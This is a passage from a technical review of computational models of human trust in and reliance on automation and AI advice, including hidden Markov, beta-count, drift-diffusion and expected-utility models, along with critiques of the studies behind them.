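| Sees nothing, returns to first impression at once (b₀ = 1) | 3 |
| Sees nothing, returns to it slowly (b₀ = 50) | About 90 |
| Sees nothing, keeps the latest belief (b₀ extremely large) | Never |

In the second and third rows, operators return to automatic control because they forget the fault, so they would return just as soon if nobody had fixed the controller. A model could therefore predict the right amount of reliance after a repair for the wrong reason. To check for this, an experimenter should include some controllers that stay broken.

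See's data do little to show which of these rows is realistic. Gao and Lee found that, compared with very low or very high values, a b₀ of 50 improved the fit by 5% in one condition and made no difference in the other three. Every trial in that experiment began in automatic control, so they had good reason to treat the automation as always visible. But for the same reason, the experiment was poorly suited to studying how beliefs change when people can't see the automation.

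Operators who leave the plant on automatic because they doubt they could run it by hand also get no chance to learn otherwise. In See's experiment, self-confidence rose markedly when faults in the automation led people to take over. In Gao and Lee's simulations, low initial beliefs about manual control affected the results much more than low initial beliefs about the automation. Operators saw the automation in every trial but could test manual control only by using it. Letting operators practise by hand could therefore reduce over-reliance among those who underestimate themselves.

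Gao and Lee suggest that differences in what participants could see may explain why earlier studies disagree. Trust in Lee and Moray's automatic pump controller did not fully recover after its reliability improved, whereas participants in other experiments promptly resumed using automation after it recovered. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a simulation, and the earlier experiments also differed in other ways.

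Failures may also affect trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises experiments in which a failure lowered trust by much more than a success raised it. In Gao and Lee's equations, by contrast, belief rises and falls at the same speed. Raeth and Reising report a related suggestion by the automation researcher Victor Riley that pilots who can do a task by hand, and who use automation mainly to save work, will switch it off quickly when it fails and be slow to switch it back on when it recovers. On this account, people should be slow to return even to automation they can watch all the time.

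In a later model by Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang, predicted trust is α/(α + β), where each success adds one amount to α and each failure adds another amount to β. As these totals grow with experience, each new success or failure changes predicted trust less. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that this model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's equation did on data from people who each used an automated system 100 times. However, the model predicts only trust ratings, not when a person will switch between manual and automatic control.

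### Drivers in a simulator

Lagged terms and thresholds also appear in a recent model of automated driving. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, asked 16 people to drive through a simulated city and switch the automation on and off as they liked. Some stretches had construction zones with workers in the road. When the car stopped at junctions, the drivers rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident.

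In the model, each of these three states depends on its own previous value and on whether the car is in a construction zone. For trust, the equation is

T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·d(k) + c

where d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The driver uses the automation if trust is above one threshold, if perceived risk is below a second, or if workload is above a third. Jeevanandam and Jain estimated all 12 parameters separately for each driver, which takes only about eight minutes of driving.

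The model fitted several drivers well. Trust, perceived risk or both accounted for most drivers' switches. Workload mattered for only one driver, perhaps because the drivers had nothing else to do, so watching the automation took little effort.

Fitting each driver separately avoids the assumption that everyone learns at the same speed. But the researchers again tested the model on the data they had used to fit it, and a driver who seldom switches is easy to predict. If someone leaves the automation on for 90% of the trip, a rule that always predicts "on" is right 90% of the time.

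The driving model also omits parts of Gao and Lee's model. It does not include self-confidence, and each state has a single threshold, so a driver whose trust hovers around that value would keep switching. Trust changes in the same way whether or not the automation is in control, so the model can't describe a driver who keeps avoiding a repaired system because they never see it work. This last omission did not matter in this experiment because the automation never failed.

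Lee and Moray's experiments and the driving study both depended on interrupting people to ask how they felt. Some newer models reduce this dependence by treating attitudes as hidden states. For example, *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction* estimates trust and self-confidence together from the choices and ratings of 340 people.

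## Inferring trust as a hidden state from past choices

A hidden Markov model estimates a hidden state, such as a supervisor's trust in a robot, from the supervisor's decisions to let the robot work or to take over from it. It assumes that a person is always in one of a few states, each with its own probability of reliance, and sometimes moves between them. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and current events, so earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state.

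### How one takeover changes the estimate

Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model with two states, high and low trust, to the choices of 33 people who supervised their grocery robot. They estimated an 82% chance that a person starts with high trust. For objects behind obstacles, where the robot succeeded 75% of the time, they estimated these probabilities:

| | If trust is high | If trust is low |
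|---|---|---|
| Person lets the robot work | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Trust is high next time, after a success | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Trust is high next time, after a failure or takeover | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Suppose the first object is behind an obstacle and the person takes over. People with high trust do this 6% of the time and people with low trust 57% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.06/0.57, or 0.105. Before the takeover, the odds of high trust were 0.82/0.18, or 4.6. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.48, so the probability of high trust falls from 82% to 32%.

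The researchers counted a takeover as a bad experience, so the last row of the table applies, and the chance of high trust at the next object is 0.32 × 0.67 + 0.68 × 0.12, or 30%. If that object is also behind an obstacle, the probability that the person will let the robot work is 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.70 × 0.43, or 58%, down from 85% at the start. If the person had let the robot work and seen it fail, the chance of high trust would have fallen only to 62%.

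Some decisions are much less informative about trust. When nothing blocks the robot's path, even people with low trust let it work 97% of the time, so letting it work barely changes the estimate of a person's trust.

An algorithm estimates the probabilities in the table. It starts with a guess, uses it to infer which state each person was probably in, recalculates the probabilities from those states, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The estimates are least certain for states that people seldom enter. The 0.64 in the table, for example, has a standard error of 0.27.

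### Three states behind income predictions

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied this method to AI advice. They showed 245 people 20 profiles each, listing facts such as age, education and occupation, and asked whether each person profiled earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI recommended an answer each time and was right on 15 of the 20 profiles. Participants gained 10 points for a correct answer. For a wrong one, 127 of them lost 5 points and the other 118 lost 20. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right, and therefore whether the AI had been.

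The model has three parts:

- The initial trust model predicts a person's starting state from their background and the first task.
- The trust dynamics model gives the chance of moving from one state to another. This depends on the current profile, the penalty and what happened in the previous task, including whether the person followed the advice.
- The decision model gives the chance of accepting advice in each state, and depends on the same information.

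Li and colleagues tried models with two to six states and found that three gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. They then fitted the model to four fifths of the participants and used it to predict the decisions of the rest. The model outperformed three general-purpose machine-learning methods, a linear model of trust, and a utility model in which people weigh the payoffs against the AI's record.

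The researchers present the utility model as an analytical account of reliance and their hidden Markov model as an emotional one. But the utility model estimated the AI's chance of being right only from its past accuracy, while the hidden Markov model could also use the profile and the participant's background. The hidden Markov model may have performed better because it had more information, so the result doesn't show that people rely on feelings instead of calculation.

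Removing the previous outcome's effect on trust made the model's predictions significantly worse, as did removing its direct effect on the decision. Allowing the profile and penalty to affect decisions only through trust did not make predictions significantly worse.

Trust was slightly more stable when the penalty for mistakes was higher. The chance of staying in the same trust state from one task to the next rose by 1.6 percentage points for low trust, 4.3 for medium and 2.6 for high.

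People were less likely to fall to a lower trust state after correct advice than after incorrect advice, whether or not they had followed it. For instance, people with high trust who had accepted the advice were 15 percentage points more likely to stay in that state if the advice was correct. But correct advice did not reliably move people to a higher one. It made upward moves slightly more likely overall among people who had rejected it, and less likely among those who had accepted it.

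### Why call the states trust?

Li and colleagues calculated how often people relied on the AI in each hidden state, then named the states low, medium and high trust in order of increasing reliance. They had no trust questionnaire to check these labels against. Any hidden state that predicts reliance could be labeled this way, so the states could instead reflect boredom, low self-confidence or an unemotional estimate of the AI's accuracy. They could also reflect agreement, since a participant who would have given the AI's answer anyway still counts as accepting its advice.

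People in the low state who accepted advice were 19 percentage points less likely to move to a higher state if the advice was right than if it was wrong. This result does not fit the label "trust" well, because good advice should increase trust.

Trust ratings change more as one would expect. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people took 40 picture-recognition tests with an automated aid and rated their trust in it after each one. On average, their ratings rose after correct advice, including when they had already followed it, and fell after wrong advice. This shows why researchers need ratings to check whether Li and colleagues' states are trust. It doesn't prove that they are something else, because the task was different.

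Mangalindan and colleagues compared their inferred states with participants' ratings of their own trust on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated chance of high trust rose with the ratings, but nobody gave a rating below 3. On the fitted curve, a rating of 3 corresponds to a 46% chance of being in the high-trust state, and a rating of 5 to an 81% chance. The model's high-trust state therefore includes people who would describe their trust as middling.

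### Trust and self-confidence together

Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) used ratings both to fit and to check their model in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*. At Purdue University, they had 340 people play an online game that involved steering a penguin past six obstacles. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to switch on an assistant, which made the penguin respond more or less strongly to the mouse. After each round, they rated their trust in the assistant and their self-confidence.

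The model has four hidden states, one for each combination of high or low trust and high or low self-confidence. It is "coupled" because changes in trust depend on self-confidence and changes in self-confidence depend on trust. The researchers used choices and self-confidence ratings to fit it, and kept the trust ratings for testing. They estimated these chances that a player would switch on the assistant:

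| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | About 50% | 89% |

Trust had a large effect on how much confident players relied on the assistant and almost none on how much unconfident players did. If reliance depended on trust minus self-confidence, as in Lee and Moray's equation, players with high trust and low self-confidence should have used the assistant most.

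Williams and colleagues measured predictive success as the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random round with the assistant on than to a random round with it off. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Their model achieved 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the difference between rated trust and rated self-confidence. It also achieved 0.69 at distinguishing high from low trust ratings. This gives its labels some independent support, which Li and colleagues' labels lack. However, the researchers tested the model on the same players they had used to fit its 152 parameters.

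Williams and colleagues, too, identified the high-trust states by how often players relied on the automation. These labels are also doubtful for unconfident players. Their reliance rates are almost the same in both states, so the labels depend on a tiny difference.

This may explain some strange transitions. When unconfident players in the low-trust state did worse than in the previous round, they moved to high trust at least 98% of the time. When those in the high-trust state did better, they moved to low trust at least 73% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest that these players blamed themselves for bad rounds and credited themselves for good ones. A simpler explanation is that trust can't be identified from the choices of players whose reliance doesn't depend on it.

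### A robot that acts on its estimate

A partially observable Markov decision process adds to a hidden Markov model actions that a machine can choose and rewards for it to maximise. Williams and colleagues used this framework without the rewards, while Mangalindan and colleagues used all of it to decide when their robot should ask for help.

The robot and its supervisor scored 3 points when the robot collected an object alone, lost 4 when it failed, and scored nothing when the supervisor took over. If the supervisor doesn't intervene, an attempt to collect an object behind an obstacle is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 1.25 points on average. After accounting for possible takeovers, the average is 1.18 points if trust is high and 0.54 if it is low. Asking for help earned 1 point, so the robot should ask when trust is low.

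If only immediate rewards count, attempting and asking are worth the same at a 73% chance of high trust. The best policy the researchers computed has almost exactly the same threshold, even though it also took future rewards into account. The prospect of rebuilding trust therefore seems to have had little influence on the policy. The researchers estimated that asking for help with a difficult object turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time, with a standard error of 17 percentage points.

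In a test with 18 new participants, this policy had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked for help. That gap is larger than the model predicts. The researchers estimated that a robot that never asks should average about 76 points over the 40 objects, and that even one whose supervisor always had high trust should average only about 79. Each participant worked with both robots, so the gap isn't due to differences between groups of people. Some of it may be luck in how often the robot succeeded, and the new participants may have taken over more often than predicted.

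### Trust as a count of successes and failures

Trust need not jump between a few states. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat it as a number between 0 and 1. Their formula for it, α/(α + β), is the average of a beta distribution. A success adds w_s to α and a failure adds w_f to β, and Guo and Yang illustrate the model with values of 20 and 50 for these weights. With these weights and made-up starting values of 100 and 50, a run looks like this:

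| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Success | 120 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Success | 140 | 50 | 0.74 |
| Failure | 140 | 100 | 0.58 |
| Success | 160 | 100 | 0.62 |
| After 80 successes and 20 failures in all | 1,700 | 1,050 | 0.62 |
| One more failure | 1,700 | 1,100 | 0.61 |

The early failure lowers trust by 0.15 and the late one by only 0.01. If the system's reliability r never changes, trust eventually settles at

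r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

A person who weighs a system's failures more heavily than its successes continues to underrate it however long they use it. For example, their trust in a system that is right 80% of the time could settle at 0.62, whereas equal weights would bring it to 0.80.

When trust is above 0.5, it falls more after a failure than it rises after a success, even if the person weighs both equally, because it has more room to fall. The ratio of the fall to the rise is trust/(1 − trust), so at a trust of 0.75 a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it. A large fall after a failure therefore doesn't by itself show that someone weighs failures more heavily.

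In the picture-recognition experiment, when participants' own answers were right both before and after the advice, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points out of 100 and correct advice raised it by 1.2. When both answers were wrong, trust fell by 4.2 and rose by 1.6. The falls were about three times the rises, which is close to what equal weights on failures and successes would produce. Final trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, which suggests participants may still have given failures some extra weight. But ratings aren't probabilities, so trust of 57 in an aid with 70% accuracy isn't necessarily too low.

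In the same experiment, wrong advice lowered trust less when it did no harm, an effect that a simple count leaves out. Among people whose first answer was right, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they ended with a wrong answer and by 3.7 if they ended with the right one.

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who rated their trust in a set of drones after each of 100 trials. To estimate each person's trust, they used that person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, along with what they had learned from the other 38 people. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo. OPTIMo is a probabilistic model that normally also uses people's interventions, but Guo and Yang left those out. Asking for a rating only every 25 trials raised their model's error to 0.085, so the model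 reduces the need for questionnaires but still requires some.

The model worked well for most participants, but not for those Guo and Yang call oscillators, whose trust kept swinging, or disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low whatever the drones did.

### Learning that never slows down

The beta model assumes that a system's reliability stays constant. If the system in the table became perfect after 100 trials, ten successes in a row would raise trust only from 0.62 to 0.64. The model would therefore poorly describe someone who notices that an update has fixed their software.

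A linear model by Hu, Akash and colleagues, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, keeps responding to new experience. At each step, trust T moves some of the way towards three values:

change in T = a(E − T) + b(C − T) + c(X − T)

E is the latest experience, C is a running average of past trust that gives less weight to older values, and X is a fixed expectation the person started with. Suppose T and C are 0.7, X is 0.8, a is 0.2, and b and c are both 0.1. A failure (E = 0) changes trust by −0.14 + 0 + 0.01, or −0.13, and a success (E = 1) raises it by 0.07.

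In the linear model, the thousandth failure has the same effect as the first if T, C and X are the same. The model can follow a system that changes, but it can't describe someone who has seen so much that one more error hardly matters. Li and colleagues used a version of it as one of their baselines. It sometimes matched their hidden Markov model in predicting how many people would rely on the AI, but it was significantly worse at predicting which people would.

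In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After learning whether the AI had been right, participants reported how likely it was to be right in future. Their answer did not change in 67.3% of trials, whereas both the beta model and the linear model imply that beliefs usually shift a little after each outcome.

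In the trials that could be compared with a Bayesian benchmark (a beta model with equal weights), people's reports moved about half as far as the benchmark. The reports that did move went about 95% as far. Selecting only those reports leaves out all the smallest changes, so the higher figure does not show that people update correctly whenever they update.

People may also report the same belief after it has changed. If someone's initial belief of 70% carries as much weight as ten observations, one success should raise it to 73%, and many people wouldn't bother to report such a small change. One failure should lower it to 64%, which is easier to notice. Biswas and colleagues found that reports were more likely to move when the outcome was more surprising. A hidden Markov model can produce long periods without change followed by a jump, but if people are only rounding their answers, the jumps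 would be in their reports and not in their trust.

### What response times add

A model for drivers needs to work in new situations and give an answer in seconds. For the seven drivers their model had fitted best, Jeevanandam and Jain estimated it from the first half of a drive and used it to predict the second half. Its predictions of whether the automation was on were correct more than 80% of the time for four of these drivers, but only 36% and 41% of the time for two others. One of those two had reported the same workload throughout the first half, so there were no changes from which to estimate how that driver's workload would vary.

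Unlike the models described so far, a drift-diffusion model predicts how long a decision takes as well as what the person chooses. Timing matters because taking over too late cannot prevent a crash. The model assumes that people accumulate noisy evidence until they have enough to choose.

In 2026, Ding, Hu and colleagues fitted such a model to driving decisions in *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*. They showed 30 people video clips of an automated car approaching a broken-down vehicle, in conditions that ranged from a clear road to fog with traffic and pedestrians. Each clip stopped before the outcome. Participants had six seconds to press a button for trust or distrust, and then saw whether the car succeeded. Each person made 240 decisions, for a total of 7,200, with a car that succeeded 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

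In the model, evidence starts at a point z between 0 and a. It drifts at an average rate v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a (trust) or 0 (distrust). The drift rate measures how strongly the evidence favours trust, a measures how much evidence the person requires, and z represents any initial leaning. A fourth parameter covers the time needed to see the scene and press the button. The chance of choosing trust is

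P(trust) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

If the person starts halfway between the boundaries, this simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−va)). Choices alone then identify only the product of v and a. For example, one driver might find the scene clear and need little evidence (v = 1, a = 1.33), while another finds it less clear and needs twice as much (v = 0.5, a = 2.66). Both would choose trust 79% of the time, but the first would take about 0.4 seconds on average and the second about 1.5. Researchers can therefore use response times to tell strong evidence from low caution, which they can't do from the rate of reliance alone.

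Response times can also reveal an initial leaning. People who lean towards trust before they see the scene decide to trust faster than they decide to distrust, whereas people who start halfway between the two take equally long on average over either choice. Researchers can use this difference to separate a standing attitude towards a system from a judgement about the situation at hand.

Ding and colleagues found that when the car was more reliable, people decided faster and their evidence drifted more strongly towards trust. Harder scenes weakened this drift when the car was right half the time, but not when it was right 90% of the time. The researchers attribute the lack of an effect at 90% to habit, though habit would more naturally appear as a starting point closer to trust than as stronger evidence in each scene.

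The researchers also used the model to estimate how often people trust the automation when it fails (over-trust) or distrust it when it would succeed (under-trust). In one scenario of medium difficulty with 70% reliability, the model predicts that people eventually choose trust 79.1% of the time and distrust 20.9% of the time. Multiplying 79.1% by the 30% chance of failure gives a 23.7% chance of over-trust, and multiplying 20.9% by the 70% chance of success gives a 14.6% chance of under-trust. The model can make the same calculation for any earlier moment, when some people would still be undecided.

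These multiplications assume that people are no more likely to distrust the car when it is about to fail than when it is about to succeed. If the clips contained any useful clues, both figures would be too high. Counting how often participants trusted a car that then failed would avoid this assumption.

The payoffs also complicate the term "over-trust". Participants gained 10 points for trusting a car that succeeded and lost 10 for trusting one that failed. They gained 5 points for distrusting a car that failed and nothing for distrusting one that succeeded. Trust therefore has the higher expected score whenever the chance of success is above 60%. With a 70% reliable car and no useful clues, the best strategy is to trust it every time, which would produce "over-trust" in 30% of trials.

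Participants watched clips and did not have to monitor a moving car, so their response times may generalize poorly to takeovers on the road. Ding and colleagues also fitted each combination of scenario and reliability separately, without modelling how one outcome affects the next decision. A hidden Markov model could add this link by letting the trust state set the starting point for each decision. Response times would then help infer the state, and a quick rejection could count as stronger evidence of low trust than a hesitant one.

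## Expected utility and probability weighting in accepting AI advice

Models of hidden trust explain a person's reliance on a system by their past experience with it. But people often take advice without learning whether it was right, so they must decide from the case itself, the system's answer and its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues modelled such decisions with tools from behavioural economics. In their models, a person estimates the value of accepting and of rejecting the advice, and usually chooses the option with the higher value.

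### Valuing the options and choosing one

With a reward of 1 for a correct decision, a penalty of β for a wrong one and a chance c that the advice is right, accepting is worth (1 + β)(2c − 1) more than rejecting. The logit rule turns this gap into a probability of acceptance:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ(1 + β)(2c − 1)))

The parameter δ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in utility. If δ is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, the person almost always takes the better option. In the loan example, where c is 8/11, a person with a δ of 1 accepts the warning of default 66% of the time if the penalty is 0.5 and 80% of the time if it is 2. Under the logit rule, higher stakes therefore make people less likely to pick the worse option.

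Wang and colleagues tried two other rules. Under the ε-greedy rule, people pick the better option with the same probability however much better it is. Under the double hurdle rule, people sometimes repeat their previous action without considering the new case, and otherwise follow the logit rule. Someone with a fixed trust in the AI, or a fixed distrust of it, might behave this way.

People may also treat a stated probability as if it were a different number. This idea comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain why risky choices depart from expected utility. Wang and colleagues represent the distortion with the weighting function

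w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and put w(c) in place of c when they calculate utilities. The function multiplies the log-odds of p by k. If k is below 1, every probability moves towards 50%, and if k is above 1, every probability moves away from it. With a k of 0.63, for example, people treat an 80% chance as 71%, and with a k of 1.99 they treat it as 94%. If k is exactly 1, there is no distortion and the model reduces to plain expected utility.

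### Merging two opinions

A person with an opinion of their own has to combine it with the AI's before calculating anything. In the loan example, the AI is 80% sure of default, and the user thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is right. Wang and colleagues considered four ways to merge the two figures:

| Rule | Method | Merged chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Average the two probabilities | 0.60 |
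| Naive Bayes | Add the two log-odds | 0.73 |
| Mean log-odds | Average the two log-odds | 0.62 |
| Adjusted naive Bayes | Multiply each log-odds by γ, then add | 0.50 to 0.73 |

The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks both opinions towards 50% before the person combines them. A γ of 1 gives naive Bayes and a γ of 0.5 gives mean log-odds, so three of the four rules are the same rule with different values of γ. Averaging probabilities is a different rule, and the difference is clear when one source is nearly certain. If the AI were 99% sure of default, averaging would give 70%, mean log-odds 89% and naive Bayes 98.5%.

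A person's own opinion can also affect the choice itself, after they have calculated the utilities. In this "human-adjusted" version, agreeing with the AI raises the odds that the person accepts its advice and disagreeing lowers them, and both effects are larger when the person is more confident in their own answer. Combining the ten ways to value the actions with the six ways to choose between them gives 60 possible models.

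### The loan experiment

In the main experiment, 404 US workers on Mechanical Turk each judged 40 real loans from LendingClub. They saw seven facts about each loan and its applicant, such as income and credit score, along with the AI's prediction and confidence. Wang and colleagues had calibrated the AI's confidence and told participants so. Participants gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 points (190 participants) or 20 points (214 participants) for a wrong one. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

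The monetary stakes were small. At 400 points to the dollar, a wrong answer cost 1.25 cents in the low-penalty group and 5 cents in the high-penalty group. Half of the participants finished the task, including a tutorial, in about eight minutes.

Participants saw the AI's answer at the same time as the loan, so the researchers could not observe what participants would have thought without it. The researchers estimated this from a pilot study in which 211 other people judged 40 loans each without AI and stated their confidence. They trained a neural network on these judgments to predict the average person's opinion from the facts about a loan. In tests, the network predicted the average person's answer correctly 78% of the time, and its estimates of their confidence were off by 5.6 percentage points on average.

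The models' "own opinion" is therefore an average of other people's opinions, which hides disagreement among them. If seven people in ten are 70% sure of default and the other three are 70% sure of repayment, the average belief in default is 58%, though nobody holds that belief. The models then treat a divided population as one unsure person, which can distort the estimates of k, γ and δ.

### Which models fitted best

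Wang and colleagues tested each model on people whose decisions they had not used to fit it. They scored the models by negative log-likelihood, or log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what each person did. Lower is better, and a model that always gives both options 50% scores 0.693 per decision.

Models that ignored the person's own opinion all did worse than logistic regression, which predicted acceptance directly from the facts about the loan and the AI's output. Of these models, the ε-greedy rule did best. The AI's confidence is never below 50%, so accepting always looks better if nothing else counts, and this rule therefore predicts the same acceptance rate for every loan. The logit rule predicts an acceptance rate near 50% whenever the AI is barely confident, but people probably accepted many of those recommendations because they agreed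 with them.

Adding the person's own opinion to the choice step improved every such model. Adding it to the utilities also helped whenever the model used the logit rule. The best models did both and used adjusted naive Bayes to merge the opinions. On average, they performed as well as logistic regression, and their performance varied less.

The theory-based models used pilot data on the opinions of 211 extra people, which the logistic regression did not have, and still predicted no better on average. Their main attraction is that their parameters are supposed to describe how people decide, so much of their value depends on whether the data can determine those parameters.

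The estimated chance of repeating the previous action was zero, so the double hurdle rule reduced to the logit rule. Wang and colleagues conclude that people decided case by case and that their general trust in AI had little influence. This seems to conflict with the hidden-state models, but participants got no feedback that might have changed their trust. The rule also accounts only for repetition of the last action, so it would miss a general leaning towards the AI in someone who sometimes rejects its advice.

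Using weighted rather than plain utilities made no significant difference to the best models' predictions. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people distort probabilities as prospect theory describes.

### What weighting can't explain

The weighting function leaves 50% unchanged whatever the value of k. With a penalty of 0.5 and a δ of 2, the logit rule gives these acceptance rates:

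| Chance that the advice is right | k = 0.63 | k = 1 | k = 1.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 59% | 65% | 76% |
| 80% | 77% | 86% | 93% |

Changing k affects how steeply acceptance rises but not where it crosses one half. A more elaborate weighting function wouldn't move that point either, because accepting and rejecting lead to the same two payoffs. The better option is the one with the higher chance of the good payoff, and it stays the better option under any function that gives larger probabilities larger weights. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, also can't move the crossing point here.

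Weighting therefore can't explain why most of Dzindolet and colleagues' participants chose to be paid for their own answers after learning that the detector was far more accurate. If they believed that, no value of k would make a majority choose the worse option.

The human-adjusted choice step can move the crossing point. Suppose the AI assigns an 80% probability to default and the user assigns 80% to repayment. The merged belief is exactly 50%, so the plain logit rule predicts acceptance half the time. The adjustment lowers the odds of acceptance because the user disagrees with the AI, and with moderately strong parameters (adding up to 2) acceptance drops to 35%. The user's opinion in effect enters the model twice, once in the belief and again in the choice. The adjustment could represent a real preference for one's own answer or compensate for a poor estimate of what the user thought.

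### Two parameters that act as one

Wang and colleagues estimated k at 1.99 in the low-penalty group and 0.63 in the high-penalty group. They concluded that people exaggerate how far probabilities are from 50% when little is at stake and understate it when more is at stake. But in the best model, a person first multiplies both log-odds by γ, then adds them, and then multiplies the sum by k:

log-odds of final belief = kγ × (log-odds of AI's confidence + log-odds of own belief in its answer)

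The prediction depends on k and γ only through their product, so no amount of acceptance data can identify them separately. For example, k = 1.99 with γ = 0.5 gives the same predictions for every loan as k = 0.995 with γ = 1. The product in both cases is 0.995, which is almost exactly naive Bayes without any distortion.

The paper reports no values for γ. Since γ can't exceed 1, the product is at most 0.63 in the high-penalty group, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.99 in the low-penalty group. People in both groups may have shrunk the combined evidence by different amounts, so the two values of k don't show opposite kinds of distortion.

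The standard deviations of the k estimates across five fits, 0.07 and 0.01, may understate the uncertainty in k, because any two fits shared three quarters of their participants. An algorithm that starts from similar values and is given similar data can return the same estimates each time, even if many other values fit equally well.

The overlap between the parameters also explains why weighted utilities predicted no better than plain ones. Adjusted naive Bayes already allows any value of kγ between 0 and 1 without weighting, so k adds flexibility only if people exaggerate the combined evidence. The two parameters of the human-adjusted choice step also overlap, because only their sum affects the probability of acceptance. The best model therefore has five parameters but at most three identifiable quantities: kγ, δ and that sum.

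Wang and colleagues also compared people's final beliefs in the two groups. This comparison is still valid because final beliefs depend only on the product. For most combinations of the AI's confidence and the person's own opinion, the estimated belief that the AI was right was lower when the penalty was higher. The researchers interpreted this as lower belief in AI. In the formula, though, a smaller product moves all beliefs towards 50%, including those of people who think the AI is probably wrong. If all combinations of the two opinions are treated as equally common, the evidence favours the AI in three quarters of them. Beliefs would therefore fall in most combinations even if people had become less certain in general without becoming more suspicious of AI.

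Separating belief from sensitivity is also difficult in practice. Take two people who face a penalty of 0.5, one with a product of 1 and a δ of 2, the other with a product of 0.5 and a δ of 4. In the loan example, the first person's final belief is 73% and the second's is 62%, yet they accept the advice 80% and 81% of the time. Their acceptance rates differ noticeably only when the evidence is strong. If naive Bayes gave 95%, the first would accept 94% of the time and the second 98%, so an experiment needs many confident recommendations to tell such people apart.

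A better experiment would ask people, before they choose, how likely the advice is to be right. Their answers would show how they combine the opinions, and their choices, given those answers, would show whether they then distort the resulting probability. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* makes a broader case for separating such causes.

That framework (2024) distinguishes people who misjudge how accurate an AI is from people who judge it correctly but use the wrong rule for deciding when to follow it. Both groups may make the same choice, but only the first would benefit from learning how accurate the AI is.

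### Is a smaller product a mistake?

A product below 1 can be correct, because naive Bayes double-counts any evidence that the two opinions share. If the person and the AI both arrive at 80% from exactly the same evidence, the right answer is 80%, which a product of 0.5 gives. The participants and the AI judged the loans from the same kind of information, so a product of around 0.6 could be a sensible allowance for the overlap.

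*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses what happens when people ignore the overlap between an AI's information and their own. It models the benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. When the overlap is high, the penalty exceeds the value, and people decide better without the advice.

Other researchers have nevertheless reused k as a measure of distortion. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) simulated experts to test AI advisers that stay silent when their advice would do more harm than good. They gave these experts a k of 0.63 and a γ of 0.95, on the grounds that doctors overestimate the likelihood of rare diseases. A k of 0.60 with no adjustment by γ would produce the same behaviour. Wolczynski and colleagues also combined this k with a penalty of 0.5, although Wang and colleagues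 had estimated it in the group with a penalty of 2. The advisers learned from the simulated choices, not k itself, so treating k as distortion does little harm to the simulation, but the results can't confirm that real experts distort probabilities.

### Advice as a change in how people weigh the facts

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, left out utilities and modelled advice as changing how much weight people give to each fact about a case. Without AI, a person who is judging whether a patient has diabetes multiplies each fact, such as age or blood glucose, by a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds of diabetes. Advice changes the weights:

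new weights = old weights ± AI confidence × d

The sign is plus if the AI predicts diabetes and minus if it doesn't. The list d contains one number for each fact. These numbers are all positive for people who tend to trust the AI and all negative for people who tend to distrust it.

Suppose a person's own reading of a patient gives log-odds of −0.4, or a 40% chance of diabetes, and the products of d and the patient's facts sum to 1. If the AI predicts diabetes with 80% confidence, the log-odds rise by 0.8 to 0.4, and the person now thinks diabetes is 60% likely. If the AI is 50% confident, the log-odds still rise by 0.5 to 0.1, which changes the person's answer to diabetes. Under naive Bayes, advice with 50% confidence has no effect. An experimenter could test for this difference by showing people recommendations with confidence barely above 50% and checking whether they still follow them.

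The model's account of how people think is less secure than its predictions. Changing the weights by d has exactly the same effect on the answer as keeping them fixed and adding a case-dependent number to the log-odds. Choices alone therefore can't show whether advice makes people see blood glucose as more relevant or simply pushes them towards the AI's answer.

Li and colleagues adapted the model to two other kinds of assistance. When people answer before seeing the advice, the model discards weights inconsistent with their first answer and uses separate values of d for advice that agrees with that answer and advice that contradicts it. When people see only an explanation, which highlights the two most influential facts, the model estimates how much of their attention moves to those facts.

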